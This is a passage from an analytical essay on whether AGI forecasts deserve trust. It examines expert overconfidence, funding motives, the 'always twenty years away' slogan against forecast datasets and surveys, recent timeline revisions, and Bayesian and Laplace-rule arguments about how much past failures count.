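These explain why experts might be overconfident, which a list of quotations cannot do. A skeptic who uses them still has to show that a particular forecaster today is making one of the mistakes. A forecast based on measured trends across many tasks needs a different rebuttal from one based on a single chess match. In 2021, Mitchell wrote that researchers were still debating whether more layers and more data would produce real understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing. She also expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue. Investment in AI has grown enormously in the five years since, though it could still fall.

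Brooks (2017), in an essay on seven mistakes in predicting the future of AI, agreed that AGI is possible in principle and said he would never have entered the field otherwise. He thought people had overestimated AI in the 1960s, in the 1980s, and again in 2017. But the first mistake on his list applies to pessimists as well. It comes from the futurist Roy Amara's saying that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks's example is GPS, which began in 1978 as an aid to precise bombing, was nearly cancelled several times, and won general acceptance in the US military only in the early 2000s. It now helps to synchronize electricity grids and determine which seed farmers plant where. Brooks expected AI to follow a similar course, and thought the hard question was how long the long run would be.

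Another mistake Brooks identifies is imagining a future technology as magic. He argues that Isaac Newton could not have guessed the limits of an iPhone because he would have had no idea how it worked. Seeing it give light without fire, Newton might have wondered whether it could also turn lead into gold. People who debate AGI are in much the same position. Since no one knows how to build it, they can credit it with any power they like, and no evidence can refute them. This is a fair complaint about claims of unlimited power, but it is less effective against a timeline forecast, which can be tested when its date arrives.

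Brooks also warned against confusing performance with competence. When people see someone do one thing well, they can guess what else that person can do, but they wrongly make the same kind of guess about machines. In 2017, he wrote, no program could understand a single page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Nine years later, even LeCun exempts software development from his criticism of AI. Brooks was right about the programs of 2017, but his example was a poor measure of how much time remained. People who judge AGI to be far off because machines cannot yet do some elementary thing are assuming, much like the optimists, that they know the order in which machines will overcome the remaining difficulties.

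If the argument from faulty reasoning is sound, it removes one kind of support for present forecasts. Those forecasts could still be true, and forecasters could still have other evidence for them.

### Promises that serve funding

A skeptic may also ask who gains from the forecasts. The argument then turns on the forecasters' interests:

1. Researchers and companies gain money and influence when they promise human-level machines.
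2. People who gain from a promise tend to make it whether or not they have good grounds.
3. From the Dartmouth proposal onward, most promises of human-level machines have come from people who stood to gain, and they have not supplied the grounds.
4. Therefore, the promises are not in themselves evidence that AGI is coming.

Bender's article *Artificial Intelligence* (January 14, 2026) gives the fullest recent statement of this history. She says "artificial intelligence" has been a marketing term since its first use. In her account, John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a label that would group unrelated problems together, appeal to the foundation they were asking for money, and set their work apart from cybernetics, the neighboring field led by Norbert Wiener. McCarthy later confirmed the part about cybernetics. He wrote that he had wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru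 or argue with him, which is more an academic motive than a commercial one.

Bender also objects to the proposal's opening conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate intelligence. She argues that the authors called it a conjecture to avoid having to support it or define its terms, and then went on as if it were true. She is right that the proposal contains no argument for it. But a conjecture is by definition unproven, and a research project is a sensible place to test one. The founders' honesty depends on whether they later spoke as though they had established it. Simon came close in 1957, when he told his audience that machines that think already existed.

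Her point about the label also applies today. People now use "AI" for programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, translate, recommend films, match faces and generate text. She says these are separate systems built for separate purposes, and that the shared name creates the illusion of one thing that can learn anything. This is a good explanation of how a victory at Go could make AGI seem closer than it was. It fits LLMs less well, because a single LLM can translate, write programs and solve Olympiad problems.

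Bender says that funders lost patience in the AI winters because researchers had overpromised. She cites the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation, by an American government committee, and the 1973 Lighthill report, and says both found great enthusiasm and lackluster results. She adds that the word "winter" reflects the researchers' point of view, since it treats a lack of money as bad weather. Work on practical problems such as speech and image processing continued through these periods, often without being called AI. Jonnie Penn argues in a 2020 dissertation, quoted by Voices of VR, that the words the founders Simon, Rosenblatt, McCarthy and Minsky used in newspapers and journals shaped what Americans thought possible and desirable while their ideas about computers were still "plastic".

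LeCun has made a similar point about today's executives. In May he advised people not to listen to chief executives who predict mass unemployment, because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell" (Angelo, 2026, *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'*). Yet in an interview on October 1, he called warnings by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI could kill everyone "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also called Amodei "deluded", which implies that Amodei believes his own warnings.

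The two remarks are compatible, since one is about jobs and the other about extinction, but together they show that a sales motive explains little of what executives say. Executives may exaggerate some dangers to make their products look impressive and sincerely believe in others that frighten their customers. Forlini also mentions a former employee of both companies who claimed that staff there "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Sincere beliefs can be wrong, but they need a different explanation from sales pitches.

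The standard reply to this argument is that a motive for making a claim does not show the claim is false. A drug company profits from saying its drug works, even when the drug does work. Trials the company does not control can check its claim, and outsiders can likewise test what an AI system does. Skeptics can have financial motives too. LeCun's company raised over $1 billion for its alternative to LLMs, so he has a financial interest in calling LLMs a dead end. That is not a reason to dismiss his technical arguments or those of his opponents.

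The argument is more effective against the idea that AGI is inevitable, which usually implies that it would arrive whatever anyone decided. AI research has depended on grants and investment, and twice many funders lost confidence and cut the money. If promises helped to create today's boom, then governments and investors who stop accepting those promises can slow it, and talk of inevitability discourages them from trying. But AGI could depend on human choices and still be likely. A promise that attracts hundreds of billions of dollars may even help to bring AGI about, provided that the money goes to a method that works.

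## Whether AI has always been predicted twenty years ahead

Taken literally, "always twenty years away" means that the predicted wait never changes. Forecasters in 1960 would have named 1980, forecasters in 1980 would have named 2000, and the predicted date would have moved one year later every year. If a forecaster keeps to a fixed date, the predicted wait gets a year shorter each year. Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book gave 2029 as the date for human-level machines, which was then 24 years away and is now three. Many forecasters fall somewhere in between. If a forecaster postpones the date for AGI by six months every year, the predicted wait still gets six months shorter each year.

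The phrase can also describe either one person or a whole field. Between 1962 and 1970, I. J. Good moved his own predicted date sixteen years later, twice the eight years that a constant lead time requires. But if one researcher says in 1990 that AGI will arrive in 2010, and another says in 2010 that it will arrive in 2030, neither has postponed a prediction. The first was wrong, and the second may have had better reasons. Most of the available data are about the field, so they can show whether forecasters tend to predict AGI about twenty years ahead, but rarely whether the same people keep changing their dates.

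Even the forecasts that skeptics collect vary a good deal in lead time. The first six entries in The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website that lists only failed and open forecasts, have lead times of 10, 20, 35, 30, 8 and 22 years. The average is almost 21, which may be why the slogan sounds right, but only two of the six are within five years of twenty.

### A collection of 95 forecasts

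Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) tested the slogan on a much larger collection of predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had compiled the collection for MIRI, which studies the risks of advanced AI, by searching literature published since 1950. They found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a timeline for AGI.

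The forecasts came in many forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single date. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median of a group of experts' answers. He left dates for partial AI or superintelligent AI unchanged because the collection contained about as many of one as of the other. For phrases such as "within forty years", he had to decide whether the speaker meant a range or a deadline. This matters here because taking the midpoint of the range makes it a twenty-year forecast.

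Armstrong and Sotala then sorted the forecasts into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts. 21 of the expert forecasts (34 percent) and 13 of the non-expert forecasts (39 percent) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead. These are large shares for a ten-year window, given that forecasts often differed by fifty years and seven forecasters chose dates after 2100. Still, almost two-thirds of the forecasts fell outside the window. Armstrong and Sotala fairly described the expert figure as weak evidence of a preference for that range.

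Armstrong and Sotala also looked separately at the 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed, most of them made before the AI winter of the 1980s and 1990s. These failed forecasts had much the same spread of lead times as the whole collection. The two researchers concluded that recent forecasters probably had the same biases as their predecessors.

Their paper gives a common explanation of why twenty years might suit a forecaster. A date 15 to 25 years away is close enough to make the forecaster's present work seem important, but too far away for anyone to prove the forecast wrong during their career. This may describe some people's motives, but it would have done little to protect Minsky, who was about 40 when he wrote that a generation would be enough and outlived that deadline by some twenty years.

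Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, offers a less cynical explanation. People who have no idea when a technology will arrive may settle on a date 10 to 50 years away, because under 10 years seems too soon when nobody can see a clear path, and over 50 seems overconfident unless they have a particular obstacle in mind. On this account, the forecasters are sincere, but their dates reflect which numbers feel reasonable more than they reflect anything about AI.

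Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular suspicion, that people predict AGI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The journalist Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the forecasts, and only 12 of those predicted AGI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If people timed their predictions this way, older forecasters should also name much nearer dates than younger ones. *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of the same collection by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and lead time, which is practically zero.

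### The mislabeled experts

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column recording who was an expert. It did have a column for forecasts based on "expert authority", one of several labels for how people had arrived at their dates. The number of forecasts with that label, 62, matched the number of supposed experts. The label apparently covered experts who relied on intuition and outsiders who relied on experts, so an AI researcher who built a model or gave an argument was counted as a non-expert.

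Good, Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec appear in both the expert and non-expert groups. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of AGI, counts as a non-expert, while Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article, counts as an expert. Katja Grace, who runs AI Impacts, found only about ten clearly doubtful labels among the 95, so the groups may be close to what was intended. But she thought the sorting was too unreliable to show anything about experts.

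Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction and explained that he and Armstrong had misunderstood each other about what the data meant. He maintained that other evidence, including experts' wide disagreement and past failures, still showed that they were poor at predicting when AI would arrive. The disagreement is good evidence that most individual forecasts are wrong, since people who name dates fifty years apart cannot both be right, but it is not evidence that laypeople do equally well. Armstrong and Sotala's 2014 paper on famous AI predictions, written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also reported no visible difference between experts and laypeople, and that finding is unreliable too.

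Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation and counted how many in each group had named dates 10 to 25 years ahead. Among people who worked specifically on AGI, 54 percent had, compared with 47 percent of futurists, 27 percent of other AI researchers and 13 percent of everyone else. Half of the last group had chosen dates more than 75 years away. The samples are small, and Armstrong called the data incredibly sparse. But any habit of predicting AGI in about twenty years seems to exist mainly among AGI researchers and futurists.

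### Old and new forecasts compared

AI Impacts also cleaned the collection, reducing it from 95 entries to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results that Armstrong and Sotala had counted as single forecasts, repeated forecasts by the same person less than ten years apart, and entries that did not seem to be about AGI. It also added some forecasts the original search had missed.

It also recorded two dates for each statement rather than one central date: the earliest year by which the statement implied that AGI was more likely than not, and the latest year for which it implied the opposite. Taking the midpoint of "within about 100 years" would place it fifty years earlier than "in about 100 years", though people who use these phrases probably don't mean dates that far apart. The medians under the new method were 2037 and 2033, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's. Interpretation alone shifted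 the median by up to seven years, which is a reason not to read much into small changes in lead time.

If the typical lead time is constant, lead times should not correlate with the year of the forecast. If everyone keeps to the same fixed date, the correlation should be −1. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, so later forecasters looked very slightly further ahead, and the year of the forecast accounts for less than 2 percent of the variation in lead times. Lead times were also distributed similarly in forecasts made before and after 2000. The share of forecasters who expected AGI within any given number of years differed between the two periods by at most about 15 percentage points, which could easily be chance.

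This is the best statistical support for the slogan. Muehlhauser looked at a chart that combined these forecasts with surveys and estimated by eye that the median predicted date had moved later by about one year per calendar year. But the forecasts are concentrated in the two decades before 2012, so they reveal little about trends since the 1950s. A zero correlation also means only that a very wide spread of answers stayed about equally wide, not that everyone says "twenty years".

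A constant lead time doesn't prove that forecasters are ignoring the evidence. Suppose someone believes that AGI, if it has not already arrived, has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year. That gives an even chance of AGI within twenty years. If ten years pass without AGI and nothing else changes the estimate, the chance is still even for the next twenty years, so the forecaster can honestly repeat the old lead time. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes this point in general terms. It still treats unchanging forecasts as some evidence against accuracy, because AI changed a great deal over those decades and one would expect forecasts to change in response.

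### Why past failures look so short

AI Impacts' main objection is to Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of the failed forecasts with the whole collection. At any moment, the forecasts that have failed are disproportionately the ones with short lead times, because the dates of longer ones have not come yet. To see the effect, suppose that three people make forecasts in 1980, three more in 1990 and three more in 2000. In each group one person says 10 years, one says 20 and one says 30. By 2011, with no AGI, the results are:

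| Year of forecast | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, still open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, still open | 2030, still open |

The nine forecasts average 20 years, but the six that failed average 16.7. Studying only the failed forecasts would make people seem more optimistic than they were.

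If nine more people make forecasts in 2011, six saying 10 years and three saying 20, the average of all eighteen forecasts falls to 16.7 years, and their lead times occur in exactly the same proportions as those of the six failures. By Armstrong and Sotala's reasoning, this match would suggest that the new forecasters resemble the old ones. But the new forecasters average 13.3 years and the old ones 20, and the match exists only because of this difference.

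The distortion would disappear if a century separated the groups, because the date of every old forecast would have passed. In the real collection, the distortion could be large, because typical lead times and the gaps between forecasts are both around twenty years. The resemblance that Armstrong and Sotala called uncanny is therefore no evidence that people keep making the same forecast, and with only 15 failed forecasts, it is not strong evidence that forecasts have changed either.

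### The forecasts nobody quotes

The earliest forecasts in the cleaned collection look unusually optimistic. All six from before 1980 have lead times below the overall median of 30 years. If each had an even chance of falling below it, the probability that all six would is (1/2)^6, or about 1.6 percent. That calculation treats the forecasts as independent, which is generous because most of the early forecasters belonged to one small circle. Still, the founders appear to have expected AGI sooner than later forecasters did, which counts against a constant lead time.

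Most computer scientists polled in 1972 expected it to take more than 20 years for computers to show intelligence at the adult human level. According to figures that Muehlhauser took from a 1973 paper, 27 percent chose 20 years or less, 32 percent chose 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent chose more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the participants as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. The British AI researcher Donald Michie published the results, but it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

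The largest group predicted more than fifty years, which from 1972 means after 2022, and they were right. Grace observed in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. The poll apparently offered no choice between 20 and 50 years, so it is unclear how someone who expected AGI in 30 years would have answered. It also took place sixteen years after the Dartmouth summer, by which time many researchers had seen how slow progress was. But it covers about ten times as many people as the six early public forecasts, and its median of around 50 years is longer than in most surveys taken between 2005 and 2015, which usually gave 20 to 40.

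The poll and the famous quotations probably differ because of who chose to speak. Most early publications in AI gave no timeline, and Muehlhauser suggests that skeptical researchers may have had less reason to write about one. AI Impacts compared later surveys with public statements by similar kinds of people and found that about half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than the statements did. People who expect AGI soon have something exciting to announce, and editors prefer to print it. Optimists are also more likely to enter the field. In *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), AI Impacts guesses that this tendency could shift median forecasts by around two decades.

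For about twenty years, hardly anyone published a forecast, so "always" is wrong about that period. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts in the collection from between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. All three estimated when computers would match the computing power of the brain. He knew of no survey of experts between 1972 and 2005. He also found other early forecasts that the collection had missed, so the gap may be partly due to not searching widely enough, but it fits the caution that spread through the field in the 1970s.

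Muehlhauser attributes 46 of the 65 forecasts, or about 70 percent, to three groups. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Muehlhauser puts the remainder at 29, which is probably a slip for 19, since 29 would bring the total to 75.

Many of these people were also easy for MIRI's searchers to find. One of the institute's founders belonged to the futurist group, and most of the Kruel interviews appeared on a website MIRI had created. Muehlhauser thinks searchers with contacts among machine-learning researchers might have assembled quite a different set. Patterns in the collection, including the cluster around twenty years, may reflect these circles more than the field.

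### How the dates have moved since 2016

Surveys that put the same question to many researchers avoid some of these problems. Muehlhauser thought the best one available in 2015 was a poll of the hundred most cited living AI scientists, published in 2014. The median answers gave a 10 percent chance of machines able to do most human jobs by 2024, a 50 percent chance by 2050 and a 90 percent chance by 2070. Individual answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 110 years for the 50 percent date.

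Grace and colleagues have since surveyed much larger numbers of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. In 2016 the combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, which was 45 years away. In 2022 the date was 2060, 38 years away. In 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part, it was 2047, 24 years away. The date moved earlier each time, whereas the slogan implies that it moves a year later every year.

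These answers depend heavily on wording. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to fully automate every occupation, the combined date was 2116, seven decades later than the date for outperforming people at every task. There is no obvious reason for so large a gap. Researchers may have no settled opinion, and may form one from whatever the question brings to mind. The wording stayed the same between surveys, so the fall in lead time is more informative than any single date.

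The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has published the most detailed record of how individuals changed their minds. Its members include Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, and Eli Lifland. They define AGI strictly, as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists their median dates, by which each thought AGI was as likely as not to arrive. The April 2026 figures in this table include a later revision of about a year and a half, and the oldest figures are the forecasters' rough reconstructions.

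| Time of forecast | Kokotajlo's date | Lead time | Lifland's date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | 52 years | Unknown | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 8 years | 2060 | 39 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 3 years | 2038 | 14 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 3 years | 2031 | 6 years |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | 5 years | Start of 2035 | 9 years |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | 3 years | About mid-2033 | 7 years |

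Over the whole period, both men brought their dates forward by decades. In 2026, Lifland explained that the date he gave in 2021 had reflected a general assumption that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased toward early dates. He began to bring his date forward in July 2022, after badly underestimating how fast language models would improve on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

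For nine months from April 2025, though, both dates moved later, at least three times as fast as they would have if the lead time had stayed constant. The change attracted attention because the group had just published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a well-known scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within about two years. Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. The AI Futures Project objected that they were comparing the year its forecasters had considered most likely, 2027, with newer figures that were medians. A forecaster who allows for long delays will have a median later than the most likely year, so the comparison exaggerated the change. But the newspapers were right that Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, since his own median had gone from 2028 to the end of 2030.

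The predicted dates then moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explained that programming agents had improved faster than the group expected. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time for the length of software tasks AI could complete from five and a half months to four. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their timelines were only slightly shorter and that they felt somewhat more confident.

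Less than three months later they sharply revised their forecasts. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now expect that a company will probably have AI able to replace its best human researchers during 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given only an even chance of this before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of full AGI before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

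Other forecasters also moved their dates earlier. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, collected similar revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also found many skeptics.

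Saying that AI is always twenty years away therefore misdescribes these forecasts. Researchers as a group predicted 24 years in 2023, and some of the people who follow the subject most closely now predict one or two. A skeptic can still argue that forecasts of AGI have always failed, but has to address the new evidence and cannot treat the new forecasts as the old one with a later date.

A short lead time does not prove that a date is right. Someone who took Minsky's 1967 forecast to mean 1995, and never changed that date, would have thought AGI was 28 years away in 1967, ten years away in 1985 and one year away in 1994, and would still have been wrong. Forecasters have also chosen short lead times before, as Simon did in 1960 when he allowed about ten years for machine problem solving.

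The agreement among forecasters in November is also weaker evidence than it looks. Lifland and colleagues name the METR report as the most important reason for their change, and Mowshowitz describes many of the other changes as responses to it. If METR has overestimated the speed-up, the forecasters will all be wrong together. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler methods, which mostly put the replacement of human researchers between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But most of these methods extend recent trends at AI companies, and some of those trends rely on what employees report about their own productivity, so the methods are not independent checks.

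On the other hand, the revisions show that these forecasters respond to what happens, unlike people who always answer "twenty years". They moved their dates later when progress seemed slow and earlier when it sped up. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that most forecasts over the preceding 18 months had underestimated the pace of progress. But a forecaster whose median has moved by more than two years in each direction since April 2025 could easily move it again.

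Nobody could test Simon's forecast for twenty years, but by January 2028 it should be clear whether AI companies still need their best human researchers. The newer forecasts apply only if AI development isn't deliberately slowed. Several of the forecasters are urging such a slowdown, and if it happens, nobody will find out whether the date was right.

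## How much a failed forecast counts against a new one

When 1980 passed and machines still could not do "any work that a man can do", people had good reason to trust Simon less. His failure was much weaker evidence that AGI was unlikely in the next twenty years, and the same is true of other failed forecasts of AGI. If a man wrongly forecasts rain every morning for a week and then forecasts it again, his forecast is worthless, but his record does not make rain less likely. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella should ignore him and find out how often it rains at that time of year.

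### What follows from distrusting the forecasters

Bayes' rule is a way to calculate how much new evidence should change a person's confidence in a claim. The person starts with a prior, the probability they gave the claim before seeing the evidence. They then compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. If it would be equally likely either way, the probability they give the claim should stay the same.

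Suppose someone gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and then hears forecasters say that it will come "soon", meaning within that time. Suppose also that the forecasters are informative: they say "soon" 90 percent of the time if AGI really is that close, and 30 percent of the time if it is not. Now imagine 1,000 such situations. AGI is close in 200 of them, and the forecasters say "soon" in 180 of those. In the other 800 it is not close, but they say "soon" in 240. The listener therefore hears "soon" 420 times, and AGI is close in 180 of the 420, or 43 percent. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given that":

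P(close | "soon") = P("soon" | close) × P(close) ÷ P("soon") = 0.9 × 0.2 ÷ 0.42 ≈ 0.43

Uninformative forecasters say "soon" 90 percent of the time whether or not AGI is close, perhaps because it brings in grants. They say it in 180 of the 200 situations where AGI is close and in 720 of the 800 where it isn't. AGI is therefore close in 180 of the 900 situations where they say "soon", or 20 percent, which is the probability the listener started with. Usually the listener won't know which kind of forecaster is speaking. If there is a 30 percent chance that the forecasters are informative, the expected number of false alarms is 0.3 × 240 + 0.7 × 720, or 576.

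| Chance that the forecasters are informative | "Soon" when AGI is close (of 200) | "Soon" when it is not (of 800) | Chance of AGI after hearing "soon" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 30% | 180 | 576 | 24% |
| 0% | 180 | 720 | 20% |

If a skeptic persuades the listener that the forecasters are uninformative, the chance falls from 43 percent to 20. Distrust alone cannot lower it further. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that when people have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

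To get below 20 percent, the skeptic has to show that forecasters say "soon" more often when AGI is far away than when it is close. If they said it 60 percent of the time when AGI was close and 90 percent of the time when it was not, hearing it would lower the chance of AGI being close from 20 percent to 14 percent. Forecasters might follow this pattern, because they are most confident during booms, and if booms end in funding collapses, a wave of confident forecasts might be a sign of delays to come. But booms also fund research, and nobody has shown that they delay AGI more than they speed it up.

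Past failures reduce a forecaster's credibility by the same arithmetic. In the example, uninformative forecasters raise false alarms three times as often as informative ones, so each false alarm cuts the odds that a forecaster is informative to a third of what they were. A listener who started at 50 percent would drop to 25 percent after one failure, 10 percent after two and about 4 percent after three. By then, another forecast of "soon" would barely raise the listener's estimate for AGI above 20 percent. The track-record argument is strongest here, but the calculation assumes that the failures were independent and that the new forecasters resemble the old ones.

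AGI has never arrived, so nobody knows how often forecasters say "soon" when it is close. The record shows only the rate of false alarms. That may be enough for the skeptic. If forecasters say "soon" 90 percent of the time when AGI is not close, hearing it would raise a listener's estimate only to 22 percent, even if they always say it when AGI is close. But the false-alarm rate depends on which forecasters one counts. It was very high among the famous optimists of the 1960s but only 27 percent in the 1972 poll of computer scientists, close to the rate for informative forecasters in the example.

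A single failure is hard to weigh if the forecaster gave no probability, since someone who says there is a 50 percent chance should be wrong half the time. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* reports that past forecasters rarely stated how confident they were and often used terms too vague to check. One example is a 1964 forecast that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A chess computer had beaten the world champion by then, but whether that made the forecast true depends on what the forecaster meant.

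The listener also needs a prior that does not come from the forecasters. Someone who chose a prior of 20 percent because experts seemed to think AGI likely will have to lower it too after learning that the experts are unreliable.

### Seventy years of failure as evidence

Such a prior can be based on how long people have been trying. Researchers have worked on AI since 1956 without producing AGI, and this evidence doesn't depend on expert opinion. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised the rule of succession to estimate the probability that the next attempt will succeed from the record of past successes and failures.

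Laplace's famous example was the sunrise, which Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces to the philosopher David Hume. Laplace put the start of history 5,000 years back, counted 1,826,213 sunrises, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. Critics have ridiculed this for generations, but Laplace meant the rule for people who know only the count. He added, in a passage that *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) quotes, that the number would be incomparably greater for someone who understood what governs days and seasons.

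Applied to AGI, the rule treats each year as an attempt with the same unknown chance of success, and starts by treating every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. To find the answer without calculus, suppose someone drops a marker at random onto a line one meter long, and its distance in meters from the left end is the unknown chance. Each year someone drops a ball at random onto the same line, and AGI arrives if the ball lands to the left of the marker.

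After 70 years of failure, all 70 balls lie to the right of the marker, so the marker is the leftmost of 71 points. All 71 landed at random, so each was equally likely to be leftmost, and the chance that it would be the marker was 1/71. By the same reasoning, the chance of 90 failures in a row is 1/91. After 70 failures, the chance of 20 more is therefore (1/91) ÷ (1/71), or 71/91. The chance that AGI arrives within those 20 years is the remaining 20/91, about 22 percent.

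The rule gives a 1/72 chance of success in the next year alone. In general, after *r* successes in *m* attempts, it puts the chance of success on the next attempt at (*r* + 1)/(*m* + 2), as if one success and one failure had occurred before the count began.

This falls far short of showing that AGI will never come. As Zabell recounts, the philosopher C. D. Broad found in 1918 that an unbroken run of one outcome makes it probable that the outcome will always occur only if the run covers a large part of all the cases. If AI research has failed to produce AGI for 70 years, the rule gives only a 7 percent chance that it will keep failing until the field is a thousand years old.

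A skeptic can also mistakenly count the same failure twice. The forecasts of Simon and Minsky failed because AGI did not arrive. Someone who has already lowered the chance of AGI because seventy years passed without it cannot lower it again because forecasts for those years were wrong, unless they show that a forecast of "soon" is itself evidence that AGI is less likely.

Laplace's rule also needs a unit of time, and nothing in the history of AI requires that unit to be a year. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake. One counts a single quiet decade and gets a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too, while the other counts ten quiet years and gets 11/21 for the same outcome. They have the same evidence, but their different units give them different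 priors.

Sevilla and Erdil recommend a formula that does not depend on the unit of time. If an event has not happened in a time *T*, the chance that it does not happen in a further time *t* is 1 ÷ (1 + *t*/*T*). After 70 years without AGI, this gives a chance of 20/90 that it arrives in the next 20, still about 22 percent. The choice of unit matters little over so long a period anyway, since counting in decades gives 20 percent and counting in months gives 22.

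The bigger problem is that a rule based only on elapsed time leaves out what people know about how long such things take. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed an equivalent formula for predicting how long anything will last from its age. In *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, the physicist Carlton Caves applied it to the Broadway musical *Cats*, which had run for 6,263 days by the end of November 1999 and closed the following September. The formula gave the show a one-in-five chance of running for at least another 68.6 years, though anyone who follows the theater knows that musicals rarely last that long.

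For AGI, Laplace's rule ignores the fact that ambitious research usually takes a long time. Somebody who used it in 1956 would have given AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first year and a 91 percent chance within ten, a more optimistic forecast than Simon's. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule does badly in this situation, when there was reason to expect a long wait and the observed period is still short by comparison.

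### Davidson's correction

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to account for that knowledge. He asked what someone should believe about AGI if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since received only yearly figures on the size of the research effort and the news that AGI had not arrived. Laplace's rule, applied at the end of 2020, gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this was far too high, because the rule starts with a 50 percent chance of success in the first year.

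Davidson's remedy is to choose a more reasonable first-year chance and lower it as failures accumulate. In the version he mostly used, a first-year chance of 1/*N* falls to 1/(*N* + *n*) after *n* failed years. The chance of success within the next *t* years is then *t* ÷ (*N* + *n* + *t* − 1). Setting *N* to 2 gives Laplace's rule. His central choice, a first-year chance of 1/300, gives an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years of work.

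With this formula one can see how much the seventy years of failure matter to people who started with different expectations:

| Chance of AGI in the first year | Chance within 20 years, as of 1956 | Chance within 20 years, as of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 95% | 22% |
| 1/50 | 29% | 14% |
| 1/100 | 17% | 11% |
| 1/300 | 6% | 5% |
| 1/1000 | 2.0% | 1.8% |

Seventy years of failure should have shaken anyone who expected quick success, but it should barely change the forecast of someone who expected the work to take centuries. At least in this version of the model, the failures can't explain why some people now give AGI a 1 or 2 percent chance in the next 20 years. Those people must have thought the problem extraordinarily hard from the start. Davidson reached the same conclusion and wrote that the main effect of the failures is to reduce confidence in very early dates.

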